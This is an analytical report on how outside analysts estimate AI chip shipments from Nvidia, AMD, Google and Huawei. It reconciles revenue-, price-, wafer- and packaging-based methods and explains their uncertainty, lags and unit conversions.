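# Reconciling independent estimates of AI chip shipments and stating their uncertainty

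## What a shipment estimate counts

AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Huawei's Ascend, are data-centre chips that do the calculations behind artificial intelligence. Most of the companies that design them do not publish how many they ship. Analysts infer the number from evidence such as revenue, factory capacity, memory supply, and what buyers spend and install.

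Estimates for the same company and year can be far apart. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, rejected that number outright and put the figure at 805,000 in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. Some of the gap may come from different definitions. John Moolenaar (2025), who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, restated the 200,000 as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", whereas the SemiAnalysis count includes chips whose silicon came from TSMC in Taiwan. Nobody can say how much of the fourfold difference this explains without knowing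 which chips each side meant and at what stage of manufacture it counted them.

### Why no official count exists

Nvidia's quarterly table, *Revenue by Market Platform*, lists data-centre sales of $89.0 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, but not the number of chips sold. AMD reports sales of its Instinct accelerators in a segment that also includes server processors. Google does not disclose its TPU volumes, according to Epoch AI, a research group whose public database of chip sales underlies much of the work on this question.

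The US government collects some counts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires a company that wants to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China to tell the government how many it has shipped to American customers, and limits its shipments to China to half that number. Little of this data is public. In July 2026 Kessler confirmed that Chinese firms had bought H200s and said there had been "very few shipments", but gave no figure, according to the FDD (2026), a Washington think tank.

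So outsiders had to estimate how many chips the cap allowed. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) gives a figure of 850,000. The calculation starts from Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia had sold 4.3 million Hopper-generation chips, of which two million were judged to be H200s. It assumes that 85% of those H200s went to American users, and halves the result. The weak step is the estimate of two million H200s. If H200s were a third of Hopper sales instead of nearly half, the same arithmetic gives a cap of about 610,000.

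Other policies rely on the same kind of estimate. That December, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) quoted press reports that estimates of Huawei's capacity had influenced the decision to allow H200 sales at all. Moolenaar had already proposed limiting China's total computing power to 10% of America's, which no agency could administer without a count of both. He also compared the 200,000 Ascends that Huawei could make domestically with 14 million chips that American companies were deploying, although manufacture and installation are different quantities.

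### The path of one accelerator

The B300, the accelerator that made up most of Nvidia's sales by late 2025, begins as two dies, each a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. A 300-millimetre wafer holds dozens of dies. At the most advanced factories, 50 to 85% of dies pass testing, and the share falls as dies get larger, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia separately buys stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), totalling 288 gigabytes for each B300. TSMC then joins the dies and memory into a package using a process called CoWoS. If packaging fails, the dies and memory inside are scrapped too. Here, "one chip" means one package unless stated otherwise.

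Dies and packages are easy to confuse, and confusing them can cause large errors. SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC had supplied 2.9 million dies that ended up with Huawei, enough for 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, which take one die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which take two. The same supply can therefore be counted as 2.9 million dies or 1.85 million chips, and even the lower number is too high if any packages fail. Nvidia itself has counted the two dies in a Blackwell package as two GPUs.

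The finished B300 goes into inventory. Epoch AI assumes that such chips usually sell within about a quarter, but some sit for much longer. New US export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia holding 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a weaker chip it made for China. Reuters reported that it also held around 700,000 H200s at the end of that year. All of those chips appear in a count based on wafers, but not in one based on sales until somebody buys them.

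The vendor then sells the chip, often to a server maker such as Dell or Supermicro rather than to the company that will run it. A server is a complete computer built around several accelerators, typically eight in the H100 generation. A rack is a cabinet of servers; Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell packages. An order for a thousand "units" could thus mean 1,000, 8,000 or 72,000 chips. Even careful counters mix up these terms. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) has a rule of counting these parts "by GPU dies" and counts an NVL72 as 72, but the rack contains 144 dies, so the index is counting packages.

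Most estimates count a chip as shipped when its designer delivers the hardware and books the revenue. Epoch AI aims to count chips that are delivered and ready for installation but not necessarily running. A chip is installed once it is in a data centre and switched on. The time between delivery and installation varies. CoreWeave, which rents out accelerators, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. In early 2025, overheating racks delayed many GB200 systems for months after customers had received them, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

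Each estimation method counts the B300 at a different point on this path. Estimates based on TSMC's wafer revenue count it when the wafers leave the factory, roughly ten weeks before Nvidia sells the chip. Those based on packaging capacity count it when it enters the CoWoS line, about eight weeks before the sale, and those based on memory purchases may count it earlier still. Estimates based on Nvidia's revenue count the chip when it is sold, and those based on a data centre's electricity supply count it only once it is installed.

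To compare these counts, an analyst has to adjust for the lag between production and sale. Epoch AI's estimate for wafers uses an average lag of ten weeks. A quarter has thirteen weeks, so chips sold in the first ten weeks of a quarter used wafers from the quarter before, and Epoch AI assigns 10/13 (77%) of each quarter's wafer demand to the previous quarter. For packaging, an eight-week lag would give 8/13 (62%), but Epoch AI uses two-thirds. These averages are poor estimates in an unusual quarter. Epoch AI gives a range of 8 to 14 weeks for wafers and 6 to 10 weeks for packaging.

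Even a company's own chip count can be unclear about the stage and date it refers to. Amazon said in February 2026 that it had 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed". "Landed" could mean delivered or operating, and the count could be as of the end of December or the day of the announcement. Epoch AI treats 1.4 million as the best figure for the end of 2025 and suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

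### From chips to computing power

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power because chips differ so much in speed. Chip counts are therefore usually converted to H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing each chip's rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second and Trainium2 at 1,299, so one Trainium2 is 0.66 H100e, and Amazon's 1.4 million chips come to about 920,000 H100e. A chip's speed in use can be quite different from its rated speed.

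Other estimators use different units. In Senate testimony, Feith (2026) cited estimates from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that counts chips in B300-equivalents. It puts 2026 production at 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the US and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei. A B300 is equivalent to about two and a half H100s, so the US figure is about 17 million H100e. Without this conversion, it would look far too small next to an H100e figure.

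Estimates of computing power are also more sensitive than unit counts to errors about which chips were sold. Suppose Nvidia sells 100,000 chips, and an analyst believes that 60,000 are H100s and 40,000 are GB200s, which count as 2.53 H100e each. The total is 161,200 H100e. If the true split was half and half, the number of chips is the same, but the computing power is 176,500 H100e, 9% more. Real revisions can be much larger. In January 2026, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how fast Google moved production to newer TPUs and lowered its estimate of the supplier's profit margin. Its count of TPUs rose by about 5%, and its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%. A unit count that changes little between versions is therefore not evidence that the H100e figure is equally reliable.

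### Dates, totals and ranges

Nvidia's financial year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar year. Its fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so it covers nearly all of calendar 2024. Treating fiscal 2025 as calendar 2025 misdates the figures by about a year, which is a large error because revenue from AI computing rose from $38.9 billion in fiscal 2024 to $102.3 billion in fiscal 2025.

The mismatch between fiscal and calendar quarters is smaller. Nvidia's second quarter of fiscal 2027 ended on 26 July 2026 (Nvidia, 2026), so it left out most of April and included most of July. Epoch AI corrects for this by assuming a constant rate of sales within each fiscal quarter and reassigning the days to calendar quarters. Applied to Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was $75.2 billion in the first fiscal quarter and $89.0 billion in the second, this method gives about $85 billion for April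 to June, 4% less than the second-quarter fiscal figure. The constant-rate assumption is slightly wrong when sales are rising this fast. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, has fiscal quarters that run about two months ahead of calendar quarters, so its figures need a different adjustment.

Some estimates count the chips sold in a year (a flow), and others count all the chips sold up to a given date (a stock). Amazon's figure of 1.4 million Trainium2s is a stock, while an early Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million of them in 2025 is a flow. Adding the 300,000 or so that Epoch AI places in 2024 brings the forecast to about 1.4 million, in line with Amazon's figure.

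Epoch AI estimates that the chip designers it covers together sold over 10 million H100e in 2025 and about 20 million in total by the end of that year. Because about half of this computing power was less than a year old, Epoch AI can ignore retired chips with little error, and errors about the latest year matter more than errors about 2022. For the same reason, installation delays matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million of the 20 million H100e sold were in operation if chips take one quarter to install, and 12 million if they take two. Good evidence on the true delay is scarce, so anyone quoting the world's stock of AI chips should say whether the figure is for chips sold or chips running.

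Most published estimates of this kind come with a range. A 90% interval means the estimator believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it, usually with a 5% chance that it lies below and a 5% chance that it lies above. Epoch AI's estimate for Nvidia's A100 in the first quarter of 2022 is 147,645 chips, with an interval from 113,423 to 191,482. Epoch AI leaves its figures unrounded so that they add up slightly better, not because they are precise to the last digit. It is hard to fault a single interval for missing the true value, because only about ninety in a hundred should contain it.

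An uncertainty interval reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the estimator included. That A100 estimate uses a fiscal quarter that began on 31 January, so it leaves out nearly all of January, and allowing for uncertainty about A100 prices does not correct the omission. Similarly, an interval for the number of chips sold may be sound and still exclude the number of chips running.

The estimates draw on four kinds of evidence. Evidence from buyers is easier to gather than it may seem because, by Epoch AI's count, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

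| Evidence | What analysts observe | What they must assume | Where on the path it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue and prices | Designers' quarterly revenue; scattered reports of prices | Each model's share of revenue; average selling price; how much of the money paid for servers and not chips | Sale to the first customer |
| Wafers and packaging | TSMC's revenue by manufacturing process; analysts' figures for monthly CoWoS capacity | Wafer prices; dies and packages per wafer; yield; each designer's share | Wafer leaves the factory; chip enters packaging |
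| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers' revenue and remarks about HBM's share of it | Price per gigabyte; memory per chip; how much buyers are stockpiling | Memory bought, or attached in packaging |
| Buyers' spending and sites | Capital and cloud spending; electrical capacity; satellite images | Cost or power per chip; mix of models; time from delivery to operation | Purchase, for spending; installation, for power and images |

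## Estimates from revenue and prices

Companies listed on a stock exchange must report their revenue, which makes it the firmest public figure an analyst can start from. The basic formula is:

units of a chip = relevant revenue × that chip's share of the revenue ÷ its average selling price

The relevant revenue is what the company earned from accelerators, and the average selling price is what it received per chip. If a company earns $10 billion from accelerators, and 60% of that comes from a chip that sells for $30,000, it sold 200,000 of those chips. Overstating the revenue by 10% gives an estimate 10% too high, while understating the price by 10% gives one 11% too high.

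The same arithmetic can set an upper limit on shipments. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. That is less than $890 million. If Nvidia charged at least $22,000 per chip, it sold those customers no more than about 40,000 H200s.

### Nvidia, step by step

The quarter that ended on 26 October 2025 is a good example because Nvidia still published most of what the formula needs. Its data-centre revenue was $51.2 billion. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2026 Results* divides this into $43.0 billion for compute and $8.2 billion for networking (the cables and switches that connect chips). Only the compute revenue belongs in the formula. Dividing the whole $51.2 billion by the price of a chip would overstate the number of chips by 19%.

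Compute revenue still includes some software and rented cloud capacity, which brought in about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI's *Methodology* therefore treats 95 to 99% of compute revenue as hardware. At 97%, hardware revenue for the October quarter would be $41.7 billion.

The next step is to divide that money among chip models. Nvidia does not publish sales by model, but its executives give some figures when they discuss results with investors. They said Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter to January 2025, about a third of the total. A quarter later it was "nearly 70%" of compute revenue. By October the B300 accounted for two-thirds of Blackwell sales.

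If Blackwell made up 95% of hardware revenue in the October quarter, the B300 earned $26.4 billion and the B200 $13.2 billion. At about $43,000 per B300 and $37,000 per B200, the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, Nvidia would have sold 615,000 B300s and 357,000 B200s. The price range for the B300 is $38,000 to $49,000, so with uncertainty about price alone, B300 sales could be anywhere from 540,000 to 700,000.

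The hints are sometimes too vague to determine the split. For the quarter to July 2025, Nvidia put B300 sales in the "tens of billions", which Epoch AI reads as perhaps half of Blackwell revenue. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Near 88% in FY2Q26 Data Center Revenue* (2025), published that August, describes the GB200 as still the main model, with the GB300 gradually taking over. The GB200 and GB300 are B200s and B300s paired with Nvidia's Grace processor. The disagreement has little effect on the estimated number of chips, because the two chips have similar prices. If the B300's share of Blackwell revenue was a quarter rather than half, the estimate would rise by only about 4%.

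Analysts can also easily confuse a share of revenue with a share of units. I-Connect007's *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* gives a 2026 forecast in which Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, falls from 29% to 22% of Nvidia's high-end shipments. Those are shares of units. If a Rubin costs twice as much as a Blackwell, 22% of shipments would be about 37% of revenue, and putting 22% into the formula would give far too few Rubins. With unit shares, the analyst should instead divide total revenue by the average price across all models, then apply the shares.

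### Whose price, and for what

The price in the formula must be the amount Nvidia received and must cover the same hardware as the revenue, but few published prices meet both conditions.

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) traced the assembly of an H100 in *Nvidia's Ramp*. Foxconn mounts the finished chip on a module, Wistron fits eight modules and four switch chips to a baseboard, and Nvidia ships the baseboard to a server maker and books the revenue. The relevant price is therefore what the server maker pays for the board, which can be much less than what it charges its own customers. The Next Platform, a trade publication, reported a price of $57,500 for a single H100 on Dell's website and pointed out that this money goes to Dell. Dividing Nvidia's revenue by that figure instead of $25,000 would give fewer than half as many H100s.

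Nvidia also sells some complete servers, and its revenue from those includes parts other than the GPUs. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the eight GPUs in an H100 server cost $195,000 and the whole machine about $270,000, so the other parts make up about 28% of the price. The effect on Nvidia's total revenue is smaller, because Dell, Supermicro and others assemble most of the servers. A 2023 article cited by Epoch AI put servers packaged by Nvidia at 20% of its data-centre revenue. On these figures, the other parts account for between 5 and 6% of data-centre revenue, and Nvidia books some of that as networking.

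Epoch AI widens its price ranges to allow for this server revenue rather than subtracting it, and it also raised its H100 prices for 2024 and 2025. A wider range alone would not be enough, because server revenue always biases the chip count upward.

### The evidence on Nvidia's prices

Nvidia has mostly stopped publishing list prices. In 2020 it listed a new server with eight A100s at $199,000, or about $25,000 per GPU. By 2023 an A100 on its own cost around $10,000. For later chips, analysts take prices from press reports, other analysts and occasional remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

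The best price figure for the H100 and H200, which together make up most of the Hopper generation, comes from Huang. In late 2025 he said that Nvidia had sold four million Hoppers outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Both numbers look rounded. If each is off by up to 5%, the true average could be anywhere from $22,600 to $27,600.

Other reported prices vary more, partly because many reports do not specify whether the price covers a chip or its share of a server. CNBC reported in March 2024 that analysts put the H100 at $25,000 to $40,000. That September the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis as saying that Nvidia had cut the price to between $20,000 and $23,000. By 2025 SemiAnalysis thought the largest buyers could get an entire server for $190,000, or under $24,000 per GPU.

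Epoch AI counts the H100 and H200 together because Nvidia never reported their sales separately, and the H200 raises their average price. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, compared with 80 for the H100. At $10 to $20 per gigabyte, the extra memory costs Nvidia about $1,000 per chip. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of the price left after the cost of making the product, is around 75%. If Nvidia earned that margin on the extra memory too, the H200 would sell for about $4,000 more than the H100.

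According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI found in January 2026 that its code had been using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Correcting the error put its estimate of H100s and H200s above what Nvidia appeared to have sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. This was reasonable, but the Hopper prices now partly reflect Nvidia's own sales count, so a close match with that count is no longer strong evidence that the method works.

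The reports agree more closely for the H20, the weaker chip made for China. Reuters gave a price of $12,000 to $15,000 in February 2024, and TechPowerUp gave $12,000 that July. Reuters later reported analysts' estimates that Nvidia had shipped about a million H20s in 2024 for over $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates spending on the chip that year at $12.0 billion in 2025 dollars. Its revenue figure is based mainly on China's share of Nvidia's sales, so it is a useful check on the analysts' revenue estimate. It is a weaker check on the price, because Epoch AI relied partly on the same Reuters reporting for its own price estimate.

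Blackwell prices are harder to estimate because customers mostly buy the chips in NVL72 racks, whose price also covers processors, switches and cooling. SemiAnalysis put the price of a GB200 rack at $3.2 to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per GPU. HSBC estimated $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. Part of the rack price goes to Nvidia's networking business, which brought in 18% of data-centre revenue at about that time. Epoch AI uses 18% as a rough upper limit on networking's share of a rack's price.

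After the full 18% deduction, SemiAnalysis's prices are $36,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI estimates $35,000 to $40,000, then widens the range to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled". HSBC's figure after the same deduction is about $30,000, below even the wider range. If HSBC is right, Nvidia sold about a quarter more GB200s than the middle of the range implies. A lower price would also fit Nvidia's later statement that it had shipped more Blackwells than Epoch AI estimated.

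Two other estimates are relevant to the price of the GB200. Huang said in March 2024 that a B200 on its own would cost $30,000 to $40,000. Epoch AI added up the cost of the chip's parts and got about $6,400, which implies a price of roughly $26,000 to $32,000 at a margin of 75 to 80%. It gives this result less weight because nobody outside Nvidia knows the margin on that chip.

The GB300 costs more than the GB200, mainly because it has about 100 gigabytes more memory. At $15 per gigabyte and a 75% margin, the extra memory adds $6,000 to the price. HSBC estimated that a GB300 rack costs 15% more than a GB200 rack. Apple reportedly paid $3.7 to $4 million for each of its racks, or $51,000 to $55,000 per GPU. Apple is a small buyer in this market, so the largest customers probably paid less.

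The ranges that Epoch AI uses, and the number of chips that each billion dollars of revenue would represent, are as follows:

| Chip | Price range | Chips per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 | 67,000–100,000 |
| H100/H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | 29,000–37,000 |
| H100/H200, 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | 31,000–40,000 |
| H100/H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | 33,000–45,000 |
| H20, 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | 67,000–100,000 |
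| H20, 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | 77,000–100,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 24,000–30,000 |
| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 20,000–26,000 |

### Other models of Nvidia's sales

Aaron Rakers, an analyst at Wells Fargo, built a model of data-centre GPU shipments and revenue because he was frustrated with market-research firms' data. The Next Platform published it in 2024 with its own additions. Rakers counts every GPU sold for data centres, including cheap cards without high-bandwidth memory that customers use for tasks such as video encoding. The Next Platform guesses that chips with such memory, which this report calls accelerators, were only about a quarter of the units in 2022, although they brought in most of the revenue. A total from Rakers's model could therefore be several times an accelerator count for the same year, even if the two estimates agree about Nvidia's sales.

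Epoch AI leaves out the cheaper cards and assumes they earned no revenue, which adds a small error in the other direction. One analyst forecast that the L40, a lower-grade card, would bring in $2 to $3 billion in 2023. If it did, the model attributed that revenue to H100s and overcounted them by 65,000 to 98,000.

Forecasts based on revenue can be much further off than estimates of past sales. The Next Platform, working from Rakers's model, predicted that data-centre GPU sales would probably pass $100 billion in 2028. Nvidia's compute revenue alone was $102.2 billion in the year to January 2025.

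Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis worked in the opposite direction, estimating Nvidia's shipments from packaging and memory supply, buyers' spending plans, data-centre construction and server makers' orders, and then using prices to forecast revenue. Their counts should be a useful check on a model that starts from revenue, but several of Epoch AI's prices for the H100 and GB200 come from SemiAnalysis, so the two sets of counts can share a pricing error.

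### Nvidia in 2026

The Nvidia estimate has become harder to make since the October 2025 quarter. Nvidia's new revenue table divides data-centre sales by type of customer and no longer separates compute from networking. In Nvidia's *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its finance chief Colette Kress still gave the old split, with $60 billion for compute and $15 billion for networking. Converge Digest put the networking figure at $14.8 billion. In her prepared remarks three months later, Kress said only that networking had grown by 18%. Applying that growth to $14.8 billion gives about $17.5 billion for networking and leaves $71.6 billion for compute.

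Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to October 2026. If networking kept its share of about 20%, compute revenue was around $86 billion.

Even a correct figure for compute revenue now includes more than GPUs. Nvidia expects nearly $20 billion of revenue this year from central processors (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run alongside accelerators. That averages $5 billion a quarter, equal to 7% of compute revenue in the July quarter. Some of these CPUs go into racks whose price includes them, but Nvidia has also begun selling its Vera CPU separately, and analysts who don't subtract those sales will overestimate the number of GPUs. In August Nvidia also announced that it would soon ship racks of chips designed by Groq, which do a different job from its GPUs.

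The biggest gap is the price of Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in August 2026. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) reported that Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. Converting that revenue into a number of chips requires a price, and Nvidia gave only an indirect one on its August call. It estimated its revenue from Rubin at about $40 billion per gigawatt of data-centre power, compared with $25 billion for Blackwell and $18 billion for Hopper. It also said that a planned site of 4.25 gigawatts could hold about 1.5 million GPUs per generation.

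If that number holds for Rubin, Nvidia would receive $170 billion from the site, or $113,000 per GPU, and the $20 billion would represent about 175,000 GPUs. At the GB300's price, the same $20 billion would represent over 460,000. The count of 175,000 is probably too low, because the $113,000 includes processors, networking and Groq's chips, and assumes that the customer buys all of them from Nvidia. Until better price data is available, a revenue-based count of Rubins could be wrong by a factor of two.

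Prices are also about to change for reasons other than the mix of chips. Nvidia said in August that, because memory had become so expensive, it expected its gross margin to fall from 75% to about 71.5% by January 2027 and would raise prices the following quarter. It also forecast revenue growth of about 70% for the following year, and raised that forecast in November, according to Shilov. If revenue grew by 70% and prices for comparable chips rose by 10%, Nvidia would sell only about 55% more chips. The fall in margin also makes estimates based on the cost of parts less reliable, because a chip sells for four times its cost at a 75% margin but about three and a half times at 71.5%.

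### AMD

AMD reports combined revenue for its Instinct accelerators and server processors, so the analyst has to guess the accelerators' share before applying the formula.

AMD narrowed the range of plausible estimates for 2024 by saying that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion for the year and that MI300 revenue passed $1 billion in the second quarter. Epoch AI fits a smooth rise in quarterly revenue to these figures, from $0.7 billion in the first quarter to $1.8 billion in the fourth. Epoch AI's table lists Instinct as 44% of AMD's data-centre revenue for the year, but the quarterly figures imply 40%.

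Less information was available for 2025. In the second quarter, new export controls stopped sales of AMD's chip for China, and demand for the new MI325X was weak. Epoch AI estimated that Instinct made up 25 to 40% of data-centre revenue that quarter, or $0.8 to $1.3 billion. It priced the two main chips on sale at $10,000 to $20,000. The extremes of these ranges give 40,000 to 130,000 chips. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their limits at once, but the spread is still much wider than for Nvidia's B300, where price alone changed the count by about 30%.

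AMD's prices also depend heavily on the buyer. Citi estimated that Microsoft paid around $10,000 for an MI300X, while other reports give prices of up to $15,000. Epoch AI estimates a price of $6,000 to $7,500 for the MI300A, working backwards from the cost of El Capitan, a US government supercomputer with about 44,500 of the chips.

The difference between revenue shares and unit shares also matters here, because Epoch AI's account of its AMD model uses "revenue share" and "production share" for what appear to be the same numbers. Suppose AMD earns $1 billion from two chips, priced at $12,000 and $24,000, and each has a share of one half. AMD sold 62,500 chips if the shares refer to revenue, but 55,600 if they refer to units. The two readings differ by 12%, although the ranges for revenue and price are wide enough that this difference could go unnoticed.

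### Google's TPU

Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, which completes the design and arranges manufacture. The TPU revenue therefore appears in Broadcom's accounts, mixed with revenue from other products and customers. The chips also have no market price, because Google was until recently the only direct buyer.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024. Its executives said custom accelerators made up roughly 65 to 70% of this, or $7.9 to $8.5 billion, and networking chips the rest. The main customers for the accelerators were Google and Meta. Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom, and subtracting that leaves about $7 to $7.5 billion for Google.

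Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue for 2025 was almost exactly $20 billion. If custom accelerators made up 65% of that, they brought in $13 billion. Epoch AI estimates Google's part of this amount in several ways. If Google's part was 90%, it spent about $12 billion. Other analysts' models range from $11 to $13 billion. Google's capital spending rose by about 75% that year, and if its spending on TPUs rose equally fast, it reached $12 to $13 billion. The top of that range can't be right unless Broadcom's other customers bought almost no custom accelerators, because $13 billion is the estimate for all customers combined.

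To get a price, Epoch AI estimates what each TPU costs Broadcom to produce. This bill of materials has four parts: the silicon dies, the high-bandwidth memory, TSMC's packaging, and auxiliary components such as circuit boards and power delivery. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin. Because the margin is a share of the price and not of the cost, the calculation is:

price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

If a TPU v7, the newest model in the estimates, costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $10,000 for it at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60%, and $14,300 at 65%. Raising the margin from 50% to 65% increases the price by 43% and cuts the estimated number of chips by 30%.

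In early 2024 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall figure, then around 75%. In 2025 the company repeatedly said they earned less than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. On an earnings call in early 2026, Tan rejected a suggested margin of 45 to 50% and said the AI business would be "fairly consistent" with the rest of Broadcom's semiconductor business, where the margin was 68%. Epoch AI uses a range of 50 to 65%, centred on about 60%. Tan's latest remark suggests a margin in the upper part of that range, and so fewer TPUs, though he had an interest in reassuring investors.

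Outside estimates provide a partial check on Epoch AI's prices. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000, all close to Epoch AI's medians of $2,700, $6,000 and $4,100. But the firm put the v7 at $8,000, while Epoch AI's median is $12,000. The Information also reported $12,000, and another analyst estimated $13,000. A billion dollars would buy Google 125,000 v7s at $8,000 each, 83,000 at $12,000 or 77,000 at $13,000.

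The $8,000 figure is hard to reconcile with what Broadcom has said. Epoch AI estimates that a v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, so a price of $8,000 would leave a margin of 31 to 43%, below even the range that Tan rejected. At $13,000, the margin would be 58 to 65%. The $8,000 price could still be right if a v7 costs much less to make than Epoch AI estimates, but a 55% margin would require a cost of $3,600. On the present evidence, $12,000 to $13,000 is more plausible.

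The estimate depends more on the mix of models than on the price of any one of them. For $12 billion, Google could have bought 2.9 million v6es or one million v7s. Google does not publish the mix, so Epoch AI estimates it largely from conversations with TPU experts and the dates when Google announced each model. The experts said that production usually switches quickly from one model to the next, without the long overlap typical of Nvidia's chips.

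That advice led to the January 2026 revision, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their total computing power by 36%. According to Epoch AI, the v5e is now phased out by the end of 2024 in the estimate, and the v6e is dominant by early 2025. The revision also gives the larger v5p a bigger share of 2024 production and lowers the range for Broadcom's margin after 2023 from 50–70% to 50–65%. The estimated total cost of the TPUs rose by 2.73%.

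The number of units changed only slightly because larger changes partly cancelled out. Replacing a $2,700 v5e with a $4,100 v6e means a given sum buys a third fewer chips, while a lower margin makes every chip cheaper and raises the number. The average price fell by about 2%, but the average TPU in the estimate became 29% more powerful. Both versions of the estimate are consistent with Broadcom's revenue, so comparing them with that revenue could not have revealed the earlier mistake.

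TPU shipments will probably get harder to estimate from revenue too. Epoch AI notes that Google and Broadcom have recently begun selling TPUs directly to outside customers. If those buyers pay more than Google does, dividing Broadcom's revenue by the price Google pays will overestimate the number of chips.

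## Estimates from wafers and packaging capacity

Revenue estimates require a price for every chip, and outsiders can only guess the prices of the newest ones. Analysts can avoid that problem by estimating factory output. TSMC makes the dies for accelerators from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon and packages nearly all of them, so its output limits how many chips the four companies can have sold or installed.

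Each accelerator takes up space on two kinds of wafer: the logic wafer that its dies come from, and a CoWoS wafer, which has room for a limited number of interposers, the thin layers of wiring that connect dies and memory. Two formulas link wafers to chips:

chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)

The first formula converts packaging capacity into a number of chips, and the second calculates the silicon required for a given number of chips. Packaging yield appears in both because a failed package also wastes its dies. If a chip contains two dies, the analyst has to halve the number of dies per wafer.

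### A worked example

Suppose TSMC uses 10,000 CoWoS wafers for Nvidia's B200. The number of B200s this yields depends on the number of packages per wafer, which TSMC does not publish, but two forecasts from 2024 imply a figure. Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to produce around 450,000 Blackwell chips in the last quarter of that year, and the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES expected those chips to need about 32,000 wafers, which works out to about 14 packages per wafer.

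Epoch AI puts the packaging yield of the B200 at 65 to 95%. At 90%, the 10,000 wafers produce 10,000 × 14 × 0.9 = 126,000 chips. The full range of yields gives 91,000 to 133,000 chips. If Morgan Stanley's 450,000 included only working chips, the figure of 14 chips per wafer already allows for failures, and the wafers produce 140,000 chips.

The logic wafers take one more step. Each B200 has two dies of about 800 square millimetres, and a common approximation for the number that fit on a wafer is:

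dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4S − πd ÷ √(2S)

Here d is the usable diameter of the wafer and S is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC loses 3 millimetres at the edge of a 300-millimetre wafer, so d is 294. The result is about 62 dies, or 31 pairs.

Epoch AI estimates the die yield at 40 to 70%, most likely 60%. At 60%, the 126,000 B200s require 126,000 ÷ (31 × 0.6 × 0.9), or about 7,500 logic wafers. They require 11,300 at a yield of 40% and 6,500 at 70%. At the most likely yield, Nvidia needs about three logic wafers for every four CoWoS wafers, which is roughly the ratio in Epoch AI's totals for Nvidia in 2025.

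Yields also improve with practice, so an old yield figure will underestimate the number of chips. In May 2026, *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) reported yields well above Epoch AI's range for the B200. If a 98% yield applies to Blackwell, each wafer produces 9% more chips than in the example.

### Hopper and Blackwell

The formula needs a separate number of packages per wafer for each chip because larger packages take up more of the wafer. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) lists the H100 as having one die of 814 square millimetres and positions for six memory stacks. A B200 has two dies and eight stacks. Epoch AI allows 121 square millimetres per stack, so the parts cover about 1,540 square millimetres in an H100 and about 2,570 in a B200.

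Putting these areas into the approximation gives about 27 H100s per wafer and 13 or 14 B200s. The true numbers should be slightly lower because an interposer needs some space between the parts. Still, the B200 result is close to the 14 implied by the two forecasts, and a Hopper wafer holds about twice as many packages as a Blackwell wafer.

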